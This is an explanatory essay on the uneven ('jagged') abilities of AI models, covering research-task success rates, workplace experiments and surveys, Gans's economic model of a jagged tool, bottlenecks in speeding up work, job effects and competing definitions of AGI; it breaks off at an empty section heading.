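AI companies have begun to publish how often their models complete the work of in-house researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October 2026, from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

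The rate varied widely with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds broader categories, with 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. These percentages suggest that abilities are uneven even within AI research, where the company has a strong incentive to close the gaps, but they don't measure the unevenness exactly because some of the tasks are probably longer than others.

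If the middle of each time range stands for the whole range, METR's formula applied to OpenAI's figures gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The 80 per cent horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time, rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation fits a curve to two points and extends it to much shorter tasks, so it could be well off. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew slowly. After adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, he arrives at the same 16 minutes for OpenAI, and at nine minutes for Google. The agents' ability to do harder work seems to have improved faster than their reliability on short tasks.

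The two-hour horizon is far shorter than METR's horizon of a working week. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a real research task may depend on last month's discussions. METR also times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that someone familiar with the work might be up to ten times faster. The two horizons therefore use different human baselines, which could explain much of the gap.

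### Reliability on easy questions

More capable models have not always been more dependable. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. Larger and more heavily trained models got more answers right, but they still made mistakes on questions that people found easy, so there was no level of difficulty at which users could trust the answers without checking them. The newer models also declined fewer questions, and often gave a wrong answer instead.

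The best models of 2026 are much better on easy questions. On Humanity's First Exam, at least, more capable models were also more reliable.

But even the top five models on that exam got some questions wrong. Some models, including a recent version of Claude, also still answer when they should decline.

### Famous failures and their fixes

Developers have fixed several well-known weaknesses, some within months. In the table, "fixed by" is the date of a good result, and the fix may be older.

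| Failure | When models failed | Fixed by | How general the fix was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems in words | Early 2022 | March 2023, according to Kurzweil | Broad, since models went on to solve research problems |
| Convincing pictures with readable text | 2021 | Late 2025 | Broad, since it works across many styles and uses |
| Counting the letters in a word | 2023 | 2026 | Partly general, through reasoning |
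| Learning ARC-AGI-3's games | March 2026 | September 2026 | Unclear |
| The car wash question | February 2026 | Not fixed for similar questions in July 2026 | – |
| Reading analogue clocks | 2025 | Not fixed in April 2026 | – |

The best way to tell a general fix from a targeted one is to test new examples of the same kind. The models that counted letters almost perfectly when they reasoned at length had learned more than the spelling of "strawberry", though developers may have trained some of them specifically on letter counting.

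GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is harder to classify. It did much better when the software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, so an important part of the improvement was better record-keeping, which would help with many kinds of task. OpenAI may also have trained the model on similar games. An earlier OpenAI model's success in a new commercial card game suggests that at least some of the skill is general.

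This record makes progress on weaknesses look faster than it probably is. Famous failures attract developers' attention, so they are the most likely to disappear. Nobody has kept a comparable list of obscure failures from 2023 to see how many remain.

### From cheaper computing to human level

Kurzweil bases his forecast for 2029 on the price of computing. He told Science Friday that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion in the latest figures. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, though dividing his two figures gives about 19 quadrillion. The increase forms a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and the line continued as engineers moved from relays to transistors to integrated circuits. He estimated that matching a human would take about a trillion calculations per second, and said the line would reach that level in 2029.

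Good evidence supports the first two steps, that computing has been getting exponentially cheaper for many decades and that more computing tends to make models better at many things. Ruan and colleagues found the second across families of models, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models learned rarer tasks.

The evidence doesn't support the last step, from a trillion calculations per second to human level in everything. At 135 billion calculations per second for a dollar, a trillion costs less than eight dollars. Companies spend far more than that on a computer, so if computing power were all that mattered, machines should have matched people well before 2024. Kurzweil could reply that cheap computing also lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods. That is plausible, but the date would then depend on when they find those methods, which the price of computing doesn't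 determine.

Abilities that improve steadily can also reach human level at very different times. Suppose two abilities both need to improve fiftyfold. One that doubles every four months, as software horizons have recently done, will reach human level in about two years, while one that doubles every 20 months, as METR estimated for self-driving, will take more than nine. This is consistent with the general factor, because abilities can rise together at very different speeds.

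### Whether the unevenness will last

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School and helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", expects progress to come in sudden jumps. In *The Shape of AI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he argues that one weak ability can hold back a whole task, and that AI companies then concentrate on fixing it. He calls such a weakness a *reverse salient*, the historian Thomas Hughes's term for the single problem that holds up a whole technical system.

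The improvement can be sudden because one weak step can hold back a whole task. Suppose a task has four steps, and a model completes three of them 99 per cent of the time each and the fourth 30 per cent of the time. It will finish the task about 29 per cent of the time. Making the three strong steps perfect raises this only to 30 per cent, but improving the weak step to 95 per cent raises it to about 92 per cent.

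Mollick's main example is making slides. Models could already summarise a book and plan a presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw each slide as a picture, which made the task easy. The sharp rise on the Remote Labor Index could reflect several breakthroughs of this kind, or small gains in reliability at every step.

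Mollick doubts that these sudden gains will eventually produce a system that can do everything people do. He points to a comparison of models up to GPT-5, in which memory improved very little while reading, mathematics and reasoning improved quickly. He also describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 years of human labour. The model couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, which caused less than 1 per cent of the errors but meant that a person had to stay involved.

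Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that AI will probably remain very uneven. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness a structural property of current model designs and of the way developers scale them up. They cite research on abilities that appear unpredictably as models grow, though they note that other researchers attribute the sudden jumps to how tests are scored. This is a reason to expect more unevenness from current methods, but it is weak evidence about different ones. But in their own example, Gemini became less jagged from one version to the next, although only on two tests. The best evidence for their view is the more recent finding that models able to finish a week of well-defined work still did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

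Models could also stay jagged and still surpass people at everything. Mollick discusses a drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI's abilities keep expanding in every direction while human abilities stay roughly where they are. The AI remains uneven, but eventually even its weakest ability exceeds the human level. METR's finding that models were improving at computer use as fast as at software tasks supports this picture. Memory is the clearest problem for it, because models' memory has hardly improved.

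A stronger version of the claim is that a sufficiently capable AI will find and fix its own weaknesses. The best evidence for this comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of Epoch's index. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

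This shows that AI is helping its developers improve AI, but not that it is closing the gaps. Human researchers still direct the work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't examine the conclusion properly.

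To repair a weakness, a system first has to detect it, which usually means designing a good test. METR's staff found none of the models' attempts at this task useful. Models may well improve at it, and faster research could then help with weaknesses that a computer can test for in minutes. Other weaknesses will take longer to repair, however capable the model is, because testing for them is slow. For example, it takes six months to test whether a model gets better at a job over six months.

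## What does unevenness mean for people who work with AI?

An AI tool that does one task well and a similar task badly can improve a person's work on the first and harm it on the second. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in one experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They ran the experiment in 2023 with that spring's version of GPT-4, so the sizes of the effects are out of date.

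### An experiment with consultants

The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a firm that accepts about 1 per cent of applicants. Each first did a task without AI to provide a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and videos and documents on how to write prompts.

About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The project had 18 steps, including proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews with company insiders. The right answer depended on details in the interviews, and GPT-4 got it wrong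 when it was simply given all the material.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: time to reach the last step | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

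On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more steps on average, took 25.1 per cent less time and produced work that graders rated about 32 per cent higher. Those who had done worse on the baseline task gained the most. On the brand case, GPT-4 more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 15.5 per cent to about 35 per cent.

The wrong answers were also harder to spot. The graders who scored the arguments for coherence didn't know which brand was correct, and they gave wrong answers higher scores when the consultant had used GPT-4. A manager who judged the reports by how well they argued would have trusted a wrong one more if it was written with GPT-4. Prompt training seems to have made consultants do worse on the brand case, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be chance.

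The researchers designed the brand case to make GPT-4 fail, so the experiment can't show how often consultants run into such tasks. A current model might well solve it. Consultants would then face the same risk on whichever tasks current models fail, and they would have to find out which those are.

### Later evidence from workplaces

Other studies with models of that period disagree about who benefits. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite one in which less skilled customer-support workers gained the most and the most skilled gained almost nothing. In another, on small businesses in Kenya, successful entrepreneurs benefited from an AI's advice, while struggling ones tended to do worse when they followed it. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) concludes from more recent studies of programmers that the effect depends strongly on the task, the user, the software and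 the tool. It also cites a review of 72 studies in which AI often helped computing students finish more work, but they understood less of it.

Large surveys cover people using newer models, but they record what workers believe and have no comparison group working without AI. Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 office workers in three countries by an institute that an AI company sponsors. The workers said AI saved them about 11 hours a week, and that they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already account for that time, the net saving is about five hours. More than a third of AI sessions failed outright.

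In a Gallup survey of 21,648 US employees, 52 per cent of frequent AI users spent less time gathering information and 47 per cent drafted text faster, according to *الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يقلل وقت العمل كما تتوهم* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. But 21 per cent spent longer checking and correcting, and about four in five saw no change in the time they spent in meetings or with customers.

### Why people misjudge where AI will fail

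People judge colleagues by a few examples of their work. Someone who writes a good market analysis can almost certainly read the chart in it, because in people these abilities usually go together. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers rely on this when they hire, testing candidates for special skills and assuming that every adult can see, remember and follow a conversation. Inferring one ability from another in this way can lead to serious mistakes with a language model.

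Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people how a model had done on one question and asked whether the model would get another right. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways that a program could learn to predict, but the models were often good at different things from what people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people would choose to give it.

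A tool's average accuracy can matter less than whether its mistakes follow a pattern users know. Suppose one system is right 90 per cent of the time and makes all its mistakes on tasks with photographs, which are a tenth of the work. An office can give those tasks to a person and trust the system with the rest. A second system is right 95 per cent of the time, but its mistakes could be anywhere, so somebody has to check everything or accept that one answer in 20 will be wrong. Prunty and colleagues argue that the less accurate system may therefore be more useful.

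### Gans's model of a jagged tool

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, examines what happens when users know how good a tool is on average but not where it fails. He places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that varies randomly along the line, and the difference between the answers to two tasks a distance *d* apart has variance *d*. Neighbouring tasks therefore have similar answers, but knowing one answer isn't enough to predict the other exactly.

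The AI knows the exact answers at certain points, scattered at random with an average of λ points per unit of length. For a task *x* between two known points *a* and *b*, it draws a straight line between the two known answers and reads off its guess. The expected squared error of that guess is

σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at known points and largest halfway between them. A gap of length 2 has an error of 0.5 at its middle, and a gap of length 8 has an error of 2 there.

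A user gains 1 − σ²(*x*)/*q* by relying on the AI and nothing by doing without it. Here *q* is the user's tolerance for error, which is low when mistakes have serious consequences or answers are hard to check. The user knows λ and *q* but not where the known points are.

Users meet the AI's weak spots more often than the average gap suggests. Gans compares the line of tasks to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the walk on the 8-metre spans. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The difference is larger when the points separating the gaps are scattered at random. If there are on average λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the average task falls in a gap of 2/λ.

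Averaged over all tasks, the error is 1/(3λ). A user who can't see the gaps should therefore adopt the tool only if

*q* ≥ 1/(3λ).

A benchmark with one question from each gap, regardless of the gap's length, would give an average error of only 1/(6λ). The tool would look twice as reliable as users find it, and some users would adopt it too early.

Gans treats a larger or better-trained model as one with more known points. Doubling the number of points halves the average error. On the bridge, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but people still spend 80 per cent of the walk on the long ones. Adding points lowers error everywhere but leaves it just as uneven, which would explain why models keep surprising people while their scores rise.

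The failures do become less common. For a user exactly at the adoption threshold, Gans's formulas imply that about 38 per cent of tasks are not worth giving to the AI. Doubling the number of known points reduces that share to about 12 per cent, but the user still can't tell which tasks those are.

A user who knew the error in advance would give the tool only the safe tasks. At the threshold, where a user without that information gains nothing on average, this user gains about 0.34 per task, a third of the value of a perfect answer. A reliable warning is therefore worth most when the tool is mediocre or the stakes are high, and less as the tool improves. Users can also learn from experience where the tool works, but Gans shows that they learn slowly when tasks differ in many ways.

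Developers can also fill the largest gaps first. Evenly spacing the same number of points would halve the average error. Gans's result that unevenness survives growth depends on new knowledge landing at random. If companies concentrate on the weakness holding a task back, as Mollick expects, they would make the spacing more even.

Gans's model is a theory without data, and its assumption that tasks fall evenly along the line is doubtful. People mostly ask about common things, which training text covers best. They would therefore meet the gaps less often than Gans predicts, while specialists with unusual questions would meet them more often.

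### How slow steps limit the gain

Even a worker who knows exactly where an AI fails has to do those parts of the job in some other way. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90 hours of it 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 hours, but the other 10 hours are unchanged, so the job takes 10.9 hours and is about nine times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job becomes

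1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times faster. If the AI were 1,000 times faster instead of 100, the job would take 10.1 hours, which is hardly an improvement. If somebody found a way to halve the slow part, it would take 5.9 hours and be 17 times faster.

The gain is far smaller when AI helps with only a small part of the work. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a research project in which reading the literature and coming up with hypotheses take up 5 per cent of the time. Making those steps 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent.

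Checking the AI's output reduces the gain further. In the 100-hour job, AI saves 89.1 hours. If the worker spends a tenth of that time checking, the job takes about 20 hours, which is only five times faster. If checking takes a quarter of the saved time, the job takes about 33 hours, or three times faster.

Those fractions are realistic for scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI output and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

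About 44 per cent of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, such as running experiments or collecting data. The stock of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent of them and shrunk for about 25 per cent. Hall notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. The answers are also the scientists' own estimates.

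A longer list of hypotheses is useful only if some of them are good, and the survey didn't measure their quality. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, said many of the hypotheses seemed worth considering. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

OpenAI's records of how scientists use ChatGPT are a useful supplement because they don't depend on anyone's memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that they asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise.

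How much work checking takes depends on the field. A computer can check a formal proof, but to check a prediction about a protein, a biologist has to make the protein and test it. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in Cambridge, Massachusetts, used Google's Co-Scientist to look for ways of attacking a protein involved in most cancers. Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) adds that Pertl and a colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting the system because it had mistaken the drug's target for the drug. Her laboratory had never considered the remaining idea. But when she later ran the request again with the time and budget of a doctorate, the system found no workable hypothesis.

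### Whether unevenness protects jobs

One hypothesis about employment is that an AI with uneven abilities works alongside people, while one with even abilities would replace them. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks. An AI whose abilities rose evenly relative to a typical person's would reach human level in all ten at about the same time, and the employer could then do without the worker. An uneven AI reaches that level in some tasks years before others, so the employer still needs a person until the AI can do all ten.

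The Indian Express gives the example of the pocket calculator, which since the 1960s has been faster than any accountant but has not replaced accountants. It quotes the economist Alex Imas, who expects AI to automate some of a job's tasks and leave the worker more time for the others.

But an employer may still need fewer people. A worker whose 100-hour job now takes 10.9 hours is as necessary to that job as before, though a firm with 100 such workers could now do the same work with 11. It would have reason to keep all 100 only if customers wanted about nine times as much. Accountants kept their jobs after calculators arrived partly because arithmetic was never most of their work.

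Job losses in 2026 have been concentrated in technology companies. In April, The Indian Express found only anecdotal evidence of losses to AI in other industries. The Israeli news site Srugim, in *'הרבה יותר עבודה מבעבר'*, reports July figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a consultancy that counts the job cuts US employers announce. Employers blamed AI for 10,970 cuts, more than any other cause for the fifth month in a row. Technology companies announced 9,867 cuts for all reasons, 67 per cent more than a year earlier, although cuts across the economy fell by 46 per cent. At least 1,100 of the cuts blamed on AI were therefore in other industries.

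These numbers are small for a country with roughly 160 million workers. They fit the hypothesis because losses are heaviest in programming, where AI can do the largest share of the work. But they are weak evidence, since a company may blame AI rather than admit that its sales are poor.

Announced cuts also don't include people whom employers never hired. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, followed about 200 employees of a US technology company for eight months. Srugim reports that those who used AI took on more kinds of work, including tasks that might otherwise have justified hiring someone, and often worked longer hours. AI complemented existing employees but may have replaced some people the company would otherwise have hired.

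Nobody has built an even AI, so there is no evidence for or against the other half of the hypothesis, that such an AI would replace people. Jagged systems can already take over some work completely, such as some of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### Reorganising work around AI

Employers can cut jobs before AI can do every task in them, because they can divide the tasks differently. Suppose ten analysts each spend 36 hours a week on work that AI can do and four hours talking to clients, which it can't. AI can't do all of any analyst's job, but one person could talk to all the clients in a 40-hour week, and the firm could dismiss the other nine.

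Employers can also rebuild the slow parts. Blekhman describes Capable, a company in San Francisco that says its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the laboratory's six parts designs drugs with AI. The others include fast chemical synthesis, quality control and testing on cells and mice, and the company had to speed them all up before faster design was worth much. This would be difficult to copy in many fields. James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that so far machines can mainly run some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

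Some parts of a job will probably face more pressure to reorganise than others. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that reading and learning made up more than 35 per cent of scientists' research requests to ChatGPT in June and July 2026, and writing more than 30 per cent. Developing ideas made up 7 per cent and administration less than 2 per cent. These figures don't show that laboratories have changed who does what.

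Some tasks are also hard to separate. The one remaining analyst has to answer clients' questions about ten portfolios that an AI worked on, and may not know any of them well. In the survey of 6,000 office workers, 41 per cent said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work that they couldn't explain. The Los Angeles Times describes a junior software engineer who submitted thousands of lines of AI-written code that contained a fault. A senior engineer, already late with other work, had to find it.

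Checking AI output is the hardest task to separate from the rest, because people learn to check by doing the work that AI now does for them. Pertl could correct Co-Scientist's mistake because she knew enough cancer biology to notice it. Infobae argues that scientists acquire this knowledge over years of failed experiments and mislabelled data, so a laboratory that hands its routine work to AI may train fewer people who can tell when the AI is wrong. Companies face the same choice about beginners' work. At Grainger, an industrial distributor, the vice-president for AI says half of his job is teaching and working out with the personnel department how jobs should change, including whether to keep hiring junior staff.

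## What does unevenness mean for AGI and for AI risk?

Two people can agree about everything a model can and can't do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they weigh its strengths and weaknesses differently. Risk depends less on overall ability, since one strong ability can be enough to cause harm, even in a system that is weak at much else.

### A definition with ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. This standard is lower than Kurzweil's, which requires AGI to match an expert in every field. The paper's definition leaves out physical skills and does not measure how much paid work a system can do.

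The definition divides intelligence into ten abilities based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification psychologists developed from about a century of mental test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
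| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things that last | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
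| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A model gets no credit for exceeding the level of an educated adult. In science, it earns both available points if it is proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology, and top marks in American school exams are usually enough to count as proficient. Mathematics is capped at 10 points, so Claude would not have earned more by helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. GPT-5 writes much faster than any person but got only 3 points for speed, because the tests also cover reaction times, scanning images and moving a mouse pointer.

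Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. One task in this part is to name a person the model "met" the day before. Developers can partly make up for the weakness by putting a lot of text into a model's context, and they can reduce invented facts by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they make a system look more general than it is. They also argue that long contexts are expensive and fail when a job depends on weeks of accumulated information, so the weakness may matter even to an employer who doesn't care how a system remembers things.

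In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would presumably score higher, at least on reasoning, which under their definition includes puzzles like those in the ARC-AGI tests.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a test made for people may measure something different in a machine. A person repeating a list of digits backwards has to hold the list in mind, while a model with the list in its context is doing something closer to reading. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model might answer every question correctly but never start a task by itself.

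### Averages and minimums

A system that is perfect at nine of the ten abilities but has no long-term memory would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn that their total can mislead, because a kind of amnesia would severely limit such a system. They recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total. He starts from a family of averages,

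*Mₚ* = [ (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢᵖ* ]^(1/*p*),

where *sᵢ* is the score on ability *i* and *n* is the number of abilities. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the lowest single score as *p* becomes very negative. Fourati's own measure is the average of *Mₚ* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

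These calculations compare the system with one missing ability to a system that scores 60 on everything:

| Way of adding up | Nine scores of 100 and one of 0 | Ten scores of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90 | 60 |
| Fourati's measure | about 38 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | about 25 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | about 0 | 60 |
| Minimum | 0 | 60 |

The first system is well ahead on the ordinary average but behind on every other measure. When applied to real scores, Fourati's method lowers GPT-5's total from 58 per cent (an earlier version of that total) to 24 per cent, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 per cent.

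A weakness of the stricter measures is that their results depend heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's published scores have a geometric mean of about 15 per cent if its zero for memory is replaced with a millionth of full marks, and about 39 per cent if it is replaced with 1 per cent of full marks. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory finely enough to say which is closer to the truth.

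Fourati also points out that 24 per cent is near GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles on which one version of the model scored about 18 per cent. This is weak support, because easier puzzles would have raised the ARC-AGI-2 score without changing the 24 per cent.

The minimum score avoids the arbitrary number but depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability, GPT-5 would have earned 4 of the 20 points for it. Its minimum would have been 20 per cent instead of zero, while its average across nine equal abilities would have risen only from 57 to 61 per cent. Dividing abilities more finely can lower the minimum, and almost anyone would score zero on something if the list were long enough.

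### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced the Levels of AGI, which classify systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the six levels, from no AI at level 0 to superhuman AI at level 5. Level 4, called "Virtuoso", requires a system to perform as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue reached this level as a narrow system, but no general system had.

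Morris and colleagues say that a system's weakest general ability determines its general level. A general system with nine abilities at level 4 and one at level 1 would therefore be at level 1. A narrow ability can still have a higher level of its own, but strength in mathematics doesn't make up for weak memory when the general level is assigned.

Another option is to count successes. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and proposed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Because this rule allows two complete failures, it would suit someone who thinks general intelligence doesn't require being good at everything, but the result depends heavily on which ten tasks are chosen.

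The average of a model's scores across abilities is a reasonable summary of overall progress. The lowest score is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole job, since a single missing ability may stop the model from finishing it.

### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a researcher who works on language and AI (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). It argues that AI already has human-level intelligence, starting from the view that general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

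Their argument is roughly this:

1. People don't need to be perfect, or good at everything, to count as generally intelligent.
2. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. Fairness requires judging machines in the same way.
4. The best language models perform well enough, across enough subjects, to meet that standard.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for AGI into three tiers, according to a University of California article by Johnson. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have already reached the first two tiers and that AGI doesn't require the third.

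They also reject several common requirements for intelligence. They argue that a body isn't necessary, because people would call an alien intelligent even if it only communicated by radio. They say learning from few examples isn't necessary either, since a chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who reached the same level in one year. They compare current models to the oracle at Delphi, which could be intelligent although it answered only when asked.

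Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made this claim about earlier language models. It compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could already run any kind of program. On this view, generality comes first and quality improves later.

### Replies to the claim

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous that behaviour alone can't define intelligence. In principle, a machine could converse perfectly by looking up its replies in an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin thinks it is reasonable to consider how a system came to exist, just as a shopper who knows about realistic wax fruit should look at an apple more carefully.

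The table shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. It is less persuasive as an account of current models, since nobody had the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to write into a table in advance.

Maudlin's point about background knowledge is harder to answer, and unevenness makes it stronger. A short conversation with a stranger is good evidence of general ability because people who talk sensibly can usually also remember the conversation the next day. These abilities don't usually go together in language models, so demanding more evidence from a model than from a person is not necessarily a bias.

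Another philosopher, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with humans but call it anthropocentric to require a human ability like controlling a body. He wrote that a disembodied alien might be very intelligent and still be unable to do many things humans can. Will Conner argued that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and that comparing models to an oracle doesn't answer this.

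In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that test scores are poor evidence of flexibility in the real world. They describe pigeons that learned to recognize when a photograph had people in it, even in photographs they had not seen before, which hardly shows abstract thought. They also cite a comparison in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to hold back from judging while the models stayed confident.

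Some of their other evidence is out of date. They say the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but they cite job analyses from 2023. Models can now finish some well-defined tasks that take a person a week.

The remaining dispute is largely about what counts as "almost everything". A model that lacks lasting learning can still do almost everything if such learning is one task among thousands, but it falls well short if most jobs depend on it, as Dwarkesh Patel argues. Chen and colleagues and their critics could therefore agree on everything a model can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

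Company executives made the claim again in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, posted that "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thinks "we're there". AGI Society notes that neither Huang nor Brockman named a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

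Brockman had made a more specific prediction earlier in the year. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he predicted that AGI would still be jagged but would have a high floor, meaning it could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. People may not complete every task on it either, but a system that fails more than a quarter of them doesn't clearly have the floor he described.

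### Danger without generality

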